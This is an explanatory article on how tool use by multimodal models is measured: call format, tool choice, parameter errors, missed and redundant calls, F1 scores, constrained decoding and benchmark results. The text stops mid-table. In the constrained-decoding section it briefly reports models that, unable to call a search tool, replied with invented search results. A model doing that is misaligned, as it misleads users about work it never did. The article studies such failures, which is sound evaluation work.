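# Measuring tool use in multimodal models: format, tool choice, parameters and missed calls

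## What a tool call is and how one can fail

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes in images, audio or video as well as text. On its own it can only produce output, so it cannot look up today's exchange rate, and its arithmetic is not fully reliable. Tools fill these gaps with software outside the model, such as a text reader, an image cropper, a calculator or a search engine. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured message that names the tool and supplies its inputs. Other software then executes the call.

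Early benchmarks for text-only models checked whether calls had valid syntax and inputs. Later ones measured success on the whole task (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*). Users care about success, but a success rate doesn't show why a model failed. Two models can each complete 70% of their tasks, yet one may fail the rest because it writes calls that software can't read, and the other because it writes well-formed calls to the wrong tool. These problems need different fixes, so evaluators score each step of a call separately.

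### The loop

*Function calling*, OpenAI's developer guide, divides a tool-calling exchange into five steps. An application sends the model a request and a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call. The application runs the matching code, then sends the model a second request that includes the output. The model replies with a final answer or with more calls, in which case the last three steps repeat. With multimodal models, the first request usually includes a file, such as a photograph.

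Each tool on the list has a schema, a machine-readable description that contains the tool's name, an explanation in ordinary language of what it does, and a list of its parameters. Parameters are the tool's named inputs, and the schema gives the type of each and whether it is required. Many papers call them "arguments". The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, uses the same elements. Schemas and calls are mostly written in JSON, a text notation that puts named values between braces.

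A parser, the program that turns the model's text into data, extracts the tool's name and parameters. The application, not the model, then runs the tool with those parameters. The result can be text, an image or a sound. For example, a cropping tool can return an enlarged corner of a photograph to the model. By default, the model also chooses whether to call a tool.

Under the Model Context Protocol, a date in the wrong format produces an error message that applications should pass back to the model so that it can correct the call and retry. A bad call followed by a good one may therefore end in a correct answer, and the evaluator must decide whether to count the bad one. Some providers prevent some of these errors with constrained decoding, which stops the model from writing text that breaks the schema.

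### Models that see the image and planners that do not

Some systems show the image to the model directly. In others, a text-only language model does the planning and receives information about the image only through tools such as text readers and object detectors. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, notes that multimodal agents often work this second way, and that it lets people inspect what the tools extracted before the system acts on it.

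Benchmarks exist for both, but it is not always clear from the name which kind a benchmark is. *m&m's* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2024) contains more than 4,000 multi-step tasks involving text, images and audio, with 33 tools. However, it tested only language models, which received a file name such as "16611.jpg" in place of the picture, and it left multimodal planners to future work. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Apple, tested models that look at the images themselves.

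The same score means different things in the two settings. Suppose a planner and a seeing model each call a text reader on 80% of the tasks where the benchmark's solution includes one. The planner almost certainly fails the remaining 20%, because without such a tool it has only a file name. The seeing model may have read the image unaided, so some of its 20% may be correct answers reached with less work. For example, on *AgentVista* (2026), a benchmark of hard visual tasks, Gemini 3 Pro reached 18.18% accuracy with no tools, compared with 27.27% with all its tools.

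Wrong inputs also need to be interpreted differently, because the error may come from reading the image. A planner that sends a wrong price to a calculator may have copied it faithfully from a text reader's faulty output, while a model that sees the photograph itself may have misread it. In MM-ToolSandBox, 53% of failures came from incorrect information taken from images when the workflow was otherwise right. Smaller models failed mainly at deciding what to do, and larger ones at perceiving the images. The best of the 12 models, Claude 4.5 Opus, passed 48.8% of the scenarios, though newer models have since overtaken it.

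### A restaurant bill

Suppose a user sends a photograph of a restaurant bill, bill.jpg, and asks what a 15% tip on the food alone would be. The bill lists two dishes at 18.50 and 21.50 and a drink at 9.00. The model has three tools: ReadText, which takes an image and returns the text in it; Calculator, which takes an arithmetic expression; and WebSearch, which takes a query. Real benchmarks contain similar tasks. GTA, for example, includes reading receipts and charts. *ReGRPO* (2026) describes it as 229 tasks of two to eight tool steps each.

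Two calls solve the problem:

```
{"name": "ReadText", "arguments": {"image": "bill.jpg"}}
{"name": "Calculator", "arguments": {"expression": "(18.50 + 21.50) * 0.15"}}
```

ReadText returns the lines of the bill, the model picks out the two dishes, and Calculator returns 6.00. A model's trajectory is the ordered record of its calls and their results. The reference trajectory consists of the calls that a benchmark's authors accept as a correct solution, in this case ReadText and then Calculator.

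If the model leaves the last two braces off the ReadText call, the parser cannot read the call. ReadText then never runs, even though the model named the right tool and the right image.

If the braces are restored but the model calls WebSearch instead of ReadText, with the query "15% tip restaurant bill", the call parses. WebSearch is on the list, the query is a string as its schema requires, and the search returns pages about tipping without any error. Software that checks only the form of the call will not detect the mistake, because that requires knowing that the prices are in the photograph and not on the web.

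The missing braces are a failure of the syntactic component of tool use, which requires that a call parse and fit the schema. A program can check this from the call's form alone. The WebSearch call fails on the semantic component, which requires the right tool and parameter values for the task. Checking that requires an independent idea of what a good solution looks like, which can come from a reference trajectory, a human grader or an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's work). *ToolMATH* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its formatting errors cover malformed JSON, missing fields and wrong types, while its wrong-value errors are calls with the right types but the wrong contents.

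A program can detect a call to a nonexistent tool by checking the list of schemas. If the model called ScanReceipt, for example, the program would find no tool by that name, though a person might say that the model had chosen the wrong tool, just as with WebSearch. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) accordingly separates choosing an existing but unsuitable tool from inventing a new one.

In another run, the model reads the bill correctly and then sends Calculator the expression "(18.50 + 21.50 + 9.00) * 0.15", which returns 7.35. The tool is right, the expression is valid and the arithmetic is correct, but the expression should not include the drink. This is a semantic failure in a parameter value. We can't tell its cause from the value alone, because the model may have overlooked the words "food alone" or mistaken the drink for a dish.

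Semantic failures seem to matter more than syntactic ones in recent multimodal tests, though the evidence depends on how evaluators sort the cases. In *EgoBench* (2026), which uses first-person video, misperception and faulty logic caused most failures, and structural faults caused fewer. *TOBench* (2026) identifies tool-call and parameter errors as the most pervasive obstacle to execution, but those categories include both semantic and syntactic errors, such as wrong tools, omitted operations and invalid inputs. TOBench also found that stronger models made fewer schema mistakes.

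The model may also make no call and reply that the tip is about 7. If the task needed a tool, this is a missed call. That is fairly clear for a text-only planner, which cannot see the photograph. If a model that can see images reads the photograph itself and answers 6.00, it is doubtful that the task needed a tool. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) defines an omitted call as a reply that contains text but no call its parsers can extract, so the ReadText call with the missing braces could be put in the same category as a reply that never attempted a call.

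An unneeded call is the opposite mistake, a call on a task that required no tool. If the user had asked only what the word "gratuity" means, a WebSearch call would probably have been unneeded. Some benchmarks explicitly give credit for making no call when no tool is needed. MultiCAT-Bench, as summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), counts a response as correct if the task required no tool and the model called none, or if the task required one and every tool and parameter matched the reference.

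Finally, the model might call ReadText on bill.jpg, receive the full text, and then make the same call again. The second call is redundant rather than unneeded, because the task does need tools but this extra call adds nothing the model did not already have. The answer is still 6.00, so a success rate would not detect the repetition. Evaluators disagree about when repetition becomes an error. ToolMATH counts a second call with the same tool and the same parameters, so it would count this one. *Omni-Workspace* (2026) would not, because it requires at least five consecutive calls to one tool with much the same goal. It also exempts rechecks that resolve a genuine uncertainty.

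### Precision, recall and F1

A model can call too much or too little, and one percentage cannot register both. Evaluators borrow a pair of measures from information retrieval. Precision is the share of the model's calls that the reference wanted. Recall is the share of the wanted calls that the model made. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the bill, the reference wants ReadText and Calculator. Comparing tool names only, four possible runs score as follows.

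| Calls the model made | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReadText, Calculator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ReadText, WebSearch, Calculator | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| ReadText | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| WebSearch, Calculator | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. If a task required ten calls and the model made only one of them, precision would be 1.00 and recall 0.10. Their ordinary average would be a respectable 0.55, but F1 would be 0.18.

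An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a match. The run that taxed the drink and returned 7.35 has an F1 of 1.00 on tool names. If a match also requires correct parameter values, only ReadText matches, and F1 drops to 0.50. The tool-F1 measure in m&m's (Ma et al.) compares the set of tool names in the model's plan with the set in the reference. Because a set holds each name once, the run with a redundant second ReadText call still scores 1.00. Counting every call would give that run a precision of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.80.

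### ToolScan's seven error types

*ToolScan*, by Kokane, Zhu and colleagues at Salesforce (2024), is an early catalogue of such failures. Its text-only benchmark has 150 queries on subjects such as films, patents, spaceflight and sport, for which human annotators marked several acceptable routes. The paper sorts errors into seven types. The examples in the table apply these types to the bill.

| Error type | Example on the bill | Needs a reference trajectory? |
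|---|---|---|
| Insufficient calls | Stops after ReadText | Yes |
| Incorrect parameter value | Includes the drink | Yes |
| Incorrect parameter name | Writes "picture" for "image" | No |
| Incorrect parameter type | Gives the image as the number 1 | No |
| Repeated calls | ReadText twice on bill.jpg | No |
| Incorrect function name | Calls ScanReceipt | No |
| Invalid format | Leaves off the braces | No |

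For the five types that need no reference, a program can count errors from the model's output and the list of tools. The score for a query is 1 − e/N, where e is the number of calls with the error and N is the maximum number of steps the model may take. For insufficient calls and incorrect values, Kokane and colleagues compare the output with every reference trajectory and keep the smallest error count, so a model is not penalized for choosing one accepted route over another. Because N is the number of steps allowed, not the number of calls made, the formula taken literally would give a model 0.8 for format on a ten-step query even if it made only two calls and both had format errors.

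Models with similar success rates can differ in how often they make a particular error. GPT-4, xLAM-8x7B and GPT-4o, all models from 2024 or earlier, completed 73%, 72% and 70% of the queries, but they scored 0.84, 0.79 and 0.59 on insufficient calls, where a higher score means fewer errors. Kokane and colleagues observed that when a query contained several questions, GPT models tended to answer the first part and then stop.

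Some familiar failures have no error type of their own. "Incorrect function name" covers only invented names, so a call to WebSearch instead of ReadText would pass that check. Confusing one real tool with another is counted as insufficient calls, as happened when models mixed up patent-search functions with nearly identical names. Omitting a required parameter is counted as an incorrect value, even though it could be detected from the schema alone. No error type covers unneeded calls.

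Later work has kept the catalogue but treats it as one part of a wider set of agent failures. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures and makes tool-call errors one of six clusters, next to planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety and faults in the measurements themselves. Work with images has also added error types that a text-only benchmark had less reason to separate. *MEDVISTAGYM* (2026), a training environment for models that reason over medical images, distinguishes a malformed bounding box from a well-formed box around the wrong part of the anatomy. A schema can catch the malformed box, but catching the misplaced one requires looking at the scan. *MEDVISTAGYM* also has categories for mistakes made after the tool has run, namely misreading its output and drawing a wrong conclusion from a correct call. In the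 bill example, a model would make this kind of mistake if it made both calls correctly, got 6.00 back, and told the user to leave 46.00 as the tip.

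## Format correctness: whether a call can be read and run

Format correctness is the share of attempted calls that parse and fit the schema. Execution success is the share of calls, or of whole plans, that run without an error. Both are easy to measure because they don't need a reference trajectory, but both can reach 100% on a run that gets the tip wrong.

### The checks in order

A call first has to parse. The ReadText call with the missing braces does not, and neither does a call with an unclosed quotation mark. The result depends on the parser as well as the model. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes two ways to run the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used text-only benchmark. The evaluator can put the tool descriptions in the prompt and extract calls from the model's raw text, or let the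 server that hosts the model do both, using a parser suited to that model. If the parser is built for a different notation from the one the model uses, valid calls will look like format errors.

The parsed text must then contain a tool name and a set of parameters. `{"tool": "ReadText", "image": "bill.jpg"}` is valid JSON, and a person can see what it means, but a program that looks for the fields "name" and "arguments" will find neither. Next, the program looks up the name in the list of tools, which catches invented names such as ScanReceipt.

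The next check is that every required parameter is present and has the right type. This rules out a ReadText call with no image and one that gives the image as the number 1. But a schema may say only that a date is a string and leave the exact format to the description, so "next Tuesday" would pass the type check. Skripko (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models*, built a benchmark around such format rules because existing benchmarks, including BFCL, did not test them.

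Finally, the program runs the call. "bil.jpg" is a valid string, but no such file exists, and "(18.50 + 21.50 * 0.15" fits Calculator's schema but is missing a closing bracket. Neither mistake shows up until the tool runs. However, running tools can also produce errors that aren't the model's fault, for example if a search service is down. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, by Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), instead turns each call into an abstract syntax tree, a structured representation of the function and its parameters, and compares that with the expected call. This comparison covers content as well as form, so BFCL accuracy doesn't measure format alone.

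The web search for tipping advice and the expression that includes the drink pass all of these checks. Tools can also fail without reporting an error. For example, a text reader may return an empty string for a blurred photograph. While building m&m's, Ma and colleagues discarded 349 of the 1,565 plans that human annotators had approved, because those plans gave poor results when run. In many of them, a tool in the middle of the plan returned something wrong or empty.

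Format correctness also depends on the denominator. If ten tasks need a tool and the model attempts a call on only two of them, both times in the correct format, it scores 100% of attempted calls but only 20% of tasks. The score also changes when plans are counted instead of calls. If each call has a 95% chance of running and failures are independent, a plan of three calls runs in full about 86% of the time (0.95³).

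### Executable plans and correct tools in m&m's

m&m's dates from 2024 and its models are long out of date, but it measured execution and tool choice side by side and tested what happens when a model gets help with one of them. Its evaluation set has 882 tasks, of which 653 need three tools, 159 need two and 70 need one. The 33 tools comprise 13 machine-learning models, such as a text reader and an object detector, 11 image-processing functions and 9 public services. Ten text-only language models wrote plans for these tasks.

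Ma and colleagues used three main scores:

- **Tool-F1**, introduced above, is the F1 score on tool names.
- **Argname-F1** is the F1 score on each tool together with its parameter names, treated as one unit. "ReadText with picture" does not match "ReadText with image", and a single wrong name spoils the unit. Parameter values play no part.
- **Pass rate** is the percentage of plans that run without any error, so it is execution success counted by plan.

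The models could receive three kinds of feedback and then revise their plans. A parser reported text that it could not turn into JSON or code. A verifier checked that each tool existed, that its parameter names were right and that it could accept the previous tool's output. An executor ran the plan and returned either the output or the error message.

Across the six models with published figures, parsing feedback alone raised the pass rate by only 0.3 to 6.1 points when the models wrote a whole JSON plan at once. The average number of turns per task rose from 1.0 to at most 1.2, which suggests that few plans had failed to parse. Verification feedback made a much larger difference. The table shows scores with parsing feedback only, then with verification feedback added.

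| Model | Tool-F1 | Argname-F1 | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 42.3 → 38.8 | 45.1 → 49.0 | 38.1 → 68.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 54.4 → 54.1 | 52.5 → 65.4 | 31.5 → 71.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.7 → 80.3 | 85.0 → 85.4 | 92.4 → 92.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.5 → 79.9 | 84.9 → 85.5 | 89.5 → 96.2 |
| GPT-4 | 88.5 → 87.9 | 89.8 → 89.6 | 97.7 → 98.9 |

Llama-2-70B's pass rate more than doubled, while its tool-F1 barely changed. Llama-2-13B improved by 30 points at writing plans that ran but got 3.5 points worse at choosing tools. This is good evidence that the syntactic and semantic components can change separately, at least in weaker models. Stronger models had little room to improve, and their changes of about a point may be noise.

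Tool choice did not improve, which is unsurprising because the verifier had no information about whether a tool suited the task. The small declines occurred because models asked to fix one faulty part of a plan sometimes also replaced or removed a correct tool. Error messages from execution were often vague and could lead to the same mistake. With execution feedback in place of verification, GPT-3.5's pass rate rose by 7.3 points and its tool-F1 fell by 2.8 points.

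A related problem arose when models planned one step at a time. They tended to stop after a message such as "verification succeeded", whether or not they had done what the user asked, because they treated approval of a call's format as a sign that the task was complete.

With parsing feedback, GPT-4 had a pass rate of 97.7%, meaning that share of its plans ran without error, but only 70.6% of its plans had the reference's tools in the right order with the right parameter names. Accepting alternative plans that people had checked raised the second figure by 1.8 points. So on at least a quarter of the tasks, GPT-4 wrote a plan that ran but matched none of the accepted solutions.

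### The same task in another format

m&m's also compared plans in JSON with plans in Python code. All the models except Llama-2-7B had similar tool-F1 scores in the two formats, within 3 points, but code gave a much lower pass rate. One common fault was that the code failed to retrieve an earlier tool's output correctly. Ma and colleagues concluded that JSON was preferable when a plan has to run.

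That advice no longer holds in general. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same 309 tasks from BFCL's fourth version, once with JSON calls and once with Python scripts. Eleven models did at least as well with Python as with JSON. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 72.2% with JSON and 82.8% with Python, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84.5% and 86.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. The Python functions only returned their own inputs, so the test measured how well models write calls, not how well they use real results.

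The other three models did far worse with code. GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0%, GPT-4.1 from 81.9% to 62.1% and GPT-5.4-mini from 79.3% to 55.0%. All three wrote the two-character code for a line break where the script needed an actual line break, so any script longer than one line crashed and the task scored zero, even if the tools and values in it were right. A syntax error can therefore sharply lower a semantic score. Patel and colleagues' description of the split as one between older and newer models doesn't quite fit, because GPT-5.4-mini came out in March 2026 and GPT-5, which did not have the problem, came out in August 2025.

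The notation a model reads can also affect its accuracy. Some developers want to replace JSON with more compact notations because its quotation marks and braces make prompts longer and more expensive. Kutschka and Geiger (2026), in *Notation Matters*, tested two of these, TOON and TRON, on four benchmarks with five open-weight model configurations. In one condition, the tool descriptions and results were in the new notation, but the model still wrote its calls in JSON. Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy on one part of BFCL fell from 89% to 53% when the descriptions were in TOON. On another benchmark, the same model gained 13 points from the same change. These opposite effects would be hard to predict from any general ranking of formats.

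When the models also had to write their calls in the new notation, failures compounded. A call that did not parse led to another round of reasoning and another attempt. On tasks with many turns, these retries could add more text than the compact notation had saved. BFCL's fourth version tests format sensitivity, according to *BFCL-v4*, a documentation page for the EvalScope evaluation toolkit.

Models also differ when they all use the same format. *AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets text-only escape-room puzzles in which one tool's output becomes another's input. It counts a call as wrongly formatted if the call lacks a basic field, such as the identifier of the tool to use. Of the eleven models in this analysis, only GPT-5 averaged above 0.0 such calls per puzzle. It made 0.5 on the easiest puzzles and 2.0 on the hardest, where they were only about 2% of its calls.

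GPT-5 left out required parameters much more often, between 3.1 and 10.9 times per puzzle depending on difficulty. A schema check would catch these omissions too, so they also count against format correctness as defined here. MiniMax-M2 had no malformed calls but left out required parameters 13.4 times per puzzle at the hardest level.

Guo and colleagues attribute GPT-5's malformed calls to unfamiliar interfaces. This is plausible, but they did not test GPT-5 on the same puzzles with a different call structure, and they ran each puzzle only once per model. The later GPT-5.4 made no malformed calls. Correct format did not guarantee success. Kimi-K2 also made no malformed calls, but it solved 51.7% of the easiest puzzles, compared with GPT-5's 56.7%. *M³-Bench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also lists structural consistency among the persistent weaknesses of multimodal models.

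### Constrained decoding

Developers can prevent many format errors instead of counting them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero and scales up the rest so that they again add up to 1:

new probability of an allowed token = old probability / Z

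where Z is the total probability that the model had given to all the allowed tokens.

Suppose each tool name is a single token, and for the restaurant bill the model gives ReadText a probability of 0.5, the invented ScanReceipt 0.3 and WebSearch 0.2. The constraint removes ScanReceipt, so Z is 0.7. The probability of the right tool, ReadText, rises to 0.71, and that of the wrong tool, WebSearch, rises to 0.29.

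Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, extend this reasoning to whole outputs. Under the constraint, the probability of the correct output is its unconstrained probability divided by the product of the Z values from every step. No Z can exceed 1, so the constraint cannot lower this probability. The proof assumes that the prompt and the model's prior reasoning stay the same and that the constraint permits the correct output.

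Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models on mathematics and letter puzzles. When the prompts and output formats were the same, the models did as well with constrained decoding as without it, or better. Earlier studies had found that constrained decoding makes models reason less well, but Nguyen and colleagues found that most of this apparent loss came from comparing different prompts and output formats. They did not test tool calls.

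Constrained decoding usually improves the format of tool calls more than their accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that on BFCL, it raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points but its accuracy by only 5.5. The Llama and Mistral models in the test already wrote valid calls every time, and their accuracy did not change. In *Brief Is Better* (2026), forcing models to pick a name from the list of tools eliminated invented tools. But when the models did not reason first, one with 1.5 billion weights still picked a wrong tool from the list 24.5% of the time, and one with 7 billion did so 9.5% of the time.

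*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) helps clarify which errors constrained decoding can repair. Chavan tested five small models on 14 hand-made tasks, and with constrained decoding every output fitted its schema. Without the constraint, two models extracting data from a receipt wrote prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks, instead of as numbers. The constraint fixed this completely because the models had read the prices correctly and only the type was wrong.

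Another task needed two calls, a web search and then an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search, and the constraint didn't change this because the schema accepted a list with one call. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under one constraint tool, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still received full marks because the score for this task checked only that the parameters were present. Fourteen tasks are too few to estimate how common such cases are, but they show that constrained decoding can hide a failure from a format check.

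The method can also make a model worse at declining to call a tool. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested three small Qwen3 models in English and Korean, restricting their answers to one of ten tool names or "None". Compared with letting the models write freely, the restriction reduced correct refusals on tasks where no tool was suitable in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points. On tasks that did need a tool, it improved the choice in all six. These results are consistent with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, which holds the reasoning fixed, because only Lee's unrestricted models could write an explanation.

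The most drastic effect occurs when the constraint makes a tool call impossible to write. Many applications use a schema to force the model's final reply into JSON. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, did this while also offering tools, on business research tasks that required a search. All six open-weight models, one of which can take in images, went from calling tools in every run to calling them in none. Each condition had only five runs, but Li and colleagues traced the cause in the software for the Qwen models. These models open a tool call with a tag that begins with an angle bracket, and the JSON constraint blocked that character at every step. Neither instructing the models to use a tool nor training them further helped. GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI hosts, was unaffected.

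An evaluator who checked only format could miss this failure, because the replies were valid JSON and there were no attempted calls to score. Some replies contained invented search results. Li and colleagues restored tool calling to 100% by splitting the work into two steps. The model first called its tools without the schema, then wrote its reply with the schema and no tools. This required an extra pass through the model.

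## Tool choice: whether the right tool was called

A call can pass every format check and still name the wrong tool, as the web search for tipping advice did. Evaluators catch this error by comparing the model's choice with a reference. Different ways of scoring that comparison can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### The main measures

Tool-choice accuracy is the share of steps at which the model names the same tool as the reference. In a task with several steps, one early mistake can make the later steps wrong too, so some evaluators use teacher forcing, which means showing the model the correct history before each step, whatever it chose earlier. *TRACER* (2026), which tests a method of shortlisting tools, reports accuracy this way. The score measures how well a model picks the next tool when the earlier steps are correct, but not whether it would have taken those steps by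 itself.

Set-F1 is the F1 score on the set of tool names in the whole run, like tool-F1 in m&m's. Exact match is stricter, giving a run 1 if its set of tools is identical to the reference's and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the restaurant bill is in Swiss francs and the user wants the tip in dollars. The reference now has three tools: ReadText for the prices, WebSearch for the exchange rate and Calculator for the tip. The model may also use CropImage. In the table, accuracy by position compares each of the model's calls with the reference call at the same position, without teacher forcing.

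| Calls the model made | Accuracy by position | Set-F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReadText, WebSearch, Calculator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Calculator, ReadText, WebSearch | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| ReadText, ReadText, WebSearch, Calculator | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1 |
| CropImage, ReadText, WebSearch, Calculator | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0 |
| CropImage | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

The second run does the arithmetic before looking up any prices, but it gets full marks on both set measures because a set has no order. The third run also gets full marks on both, despite repeating a call. The fourth run harmlessly enlarges the photograph first, then does everything right. Exact match scores both this run and the last one, which crops the photograph and stops, at zero, while set-F1 gives them different scores.

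Another measure is the rate of invented tool names, the share of calls that name a tool not on the list. It needs no reference. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) divides such names into fabrications, such as "wipe_disk", and near misses of a real name, such as "read_files". With a near miss, the model may have chosen the right tool and got its name slightly wrong.

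*ToolRLA* (2026) reports that this rate fell from about 8% to under 1% after its developers listed every valid name in the prompt, returned an error message for unknown names, and trained the model to recover from such errors. It isn't clear how much each step contributed.

Many papers report a rate of "tool hallucination" instead, which usually covers more than invented names. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, add invented tools and real but wrong ones together:

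selection error rate = (requests with an invented tool + requests with a wrong real tool) / all requests

Some papers count any call as an error when no tool on the list fits the request. In one test where the user asks for a missing tool, *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) counts even a direct answer with no call as a hallucination. Rates from these papers are not comparable with each other or with a rate of invented tool names.

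### How many tools are on the list

A model that guesses is right one time in three with three tools, and one time in 500 with 500. The same accuracy therefore means more on a longer list. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, correct for chance with a measure called bits-over-random:

bits-over-random = log₂(observed success rate / success rate of random selection)

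Repantis and colleagues score retrievers, programs that shortlist tools before the model sees them, by the ratio of their success rate to chance. The score is in bits, and each additional bit doubles the ratio. A retriever succeeds when its shortlist contains the right tool. With 370 tools in total, shortlists averaging about 7 tools contained the right one 90.3% of the time, and shortlists of 50 did so 90.8% of the time. Chance alone would give about 2% for the shorter lists and 13.5% for the longer ones, so the shorter lists score roughly 5.5 bits and the longer ones 2.7.

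Longer lists also make it harder to choose the right tool. In *JTPRO* (2026), going from 500 to 1,000 tools lowered success mainly by making tool choice less accurate, while parameter accuracy on calls to the right tool stayed high. Repantis and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 87.1% of the time when it always saw five tools, and 93.1% when the list varied in length and was usually shorter. The gap was wider on requests where the retriever had ranked the right tool second to fifth (60.9% against 76.8%). The five-tool list always contained the right tool in those cases, so the errors made with it were failures of choice.

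A shortlist can also leave out the right tool, and then the model can't choose it. On one benchmark in *TRACER*, showing GPT-5.4 only 5 of 128 tools raised its accuracy by 4.7 points. Two other models also improved, and Grok-4 stayed about the same. On a banking benchmark, however, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 scored 3.4 and 2.1 points higher with the full list than with the best shortlist.

When a retriever is involved, the tool-choice score depends on both the retriever and the model. *RaTA-Tool* (2026) tests tool choice for requests that include text, images and audio. Swapping one retriever for another raised the same 7-billion-weight model's average accuracy from 17.6% to 41.5%.

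In MM-ToolSandBox, Ma and colleagues report separately how often models find the right tools and how often they call them. The models search a registry of 511 tools and see only what their searches return. The three strongest models found 87–88% of the tools in the reference solution and called 81–83%. Roughly two thirds of the tools they failed to call had therefore never come up in a search. Repackaging the same functions into fewer, broader tools, down to 30, had no consistent effect on task success. This is consistent with the other results, because the models never had all 511 tools in front of them and many of their failures came from misreading images.

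### Similar tools and unfamiliar names

Extra tools probably do the most harm when they resemble the right one. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) reports that enlarging a library from 100 to 500 tools sometimes lowered accuracy, and attributes this to near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions. But enlarging a library changes both the number of tools and their similarity, so this result doesn't show how much each contributed.

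Qi and colleagues came closer to separating them. They listed at most 10 tools, and in one condition they added two or three with names similar to the right tool's but different functions. For example, when the right tool was `currency_conversion.get_rate`, one addition was `currency_conversion.get_rate_forecast`. In another condition, they kept the list the same length and renamed the right tool `fx_historical_lookup` without changing its description. The table gives the selection error rate in percent for four recent models on text-only requests with extended reasoning switched off.

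| Model | Original list | Similar tools added | Right tool renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9 | 13.6 | 19.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9 | 17.8 | 26.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6 | 16.3 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6 | 20.3 | 31.4 |

Adding just two or three similar tools at least doubled every model's errors. Renaming a tool increased errors even more, although its description still explained exactly what it did.

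To find out why, Qi and colleagues gave six older open-weight models requests without a tool list. The models tended to propose the same tool name repeatedly, which suggests that they had learned to expect it. When the real list used a different name, an 8-billion-weight Llama model chose wrongly on 18.3% of the requests where its expectation was weakest and 79.0% of those where it was strongest. When the list used the expected name, its error rate stayed near 5%. A tool-choice score therefore depends partly on how closely a benchmark's tool names match the ones a model already knows. Some of these errors also count as invented names, because a model that keeps using a tool's old name is calling a tool that no longer exists.

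Small differences in naming or list order can change which of two equivalent tools a model chooses. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, gave five models pairs of email tools that were identical except for one parameter name. Changing "to" into "recipient_id" reduced a tool's share of the choices from an expected half to between 1% and 10%, while changing it into "receiver" left the share at 35–51%. When only the tools' names differed, models often chose the one listed first. If a benchmark accepts only one of two tools that would both work, its scores will also reflect these preferences.

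### What the request gives away

A request can hint at the right tool by sharing words with its name. "Find the conversion rate from Euro to Dollar" shares a word with `get_rate` and none with `fx_historical_lookup`, so the renaming experiment removed a hint as well as a familiar name. *Tool Retrieval Bridge* (2026) compares detailed requests with vague ones that lack terms tied to the tools. ToolRetriever did best of the retrievers on the detailed requests, but its performance fell by up to 30.72% in relative terms on the vague ones, and simpler retrievers did worse. The experiment measured which tools were shortlisted, not which one the model finally chose.

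How a request presents its information also affects which tool a model chooses. In one task set by Li and colleagues, five models had to open a pull request, a proposed change to a software repository. All five preferred a tool with separate fields for the repository's owner and name when the request gave these separately. When the request gave them as a single path, the preference weakened in every model and reversed in Qwen3.7-Plus. With list position held constant, GPT-5.4 mini's estimated odds of choosing the tool with separate fields fell from about 46:1 to about 7:1.

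*VTC-Bench* (2026) gave three multimodal models the names of the right tools for questions that require chains of image-processing tools. Accuracy rose modestly for Gemini 3.0 Flash and Qwen3-VL, and hardly at all for DeepEyes. Choosing the tools was evidently only part of the difficulty, since the models still had to put them in order and set their parameters.

Without that help, the models in *VTC-Bench* relied on a few familiar operations such as zooming and rotating. Reference solutions used about five different tools on average, while Gemini 3.0 Flash used 1.4. It still answered 50.7% of the questions correctly, within half a percentage point of the best result. A set-F1 score would have made it look much worse.

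### Seeing a tool and choosing it

All these tests give the model its tools as text. In *Beyond APIs*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead tested 13 multimodal models on physical tools, such as saws and soldering irons, that the models had to find in an image. The benchmark has 2,510 scenes made with an image generator. On average, a scene shows 8.6 tools, and the job requires 3.1 of them. The benchmark has no schemas or calls, so call format doesn't affect the results.

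Each model did two tasks on every scene. In the recognition task, it listed all the tools it could see. In the planning task, it received an instruction, such as repairing a broken trace on a circuit board, and listed the tools needed in order of use. Every plan falls into exactly one of five outcomes:

| Outcome | What the plan contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
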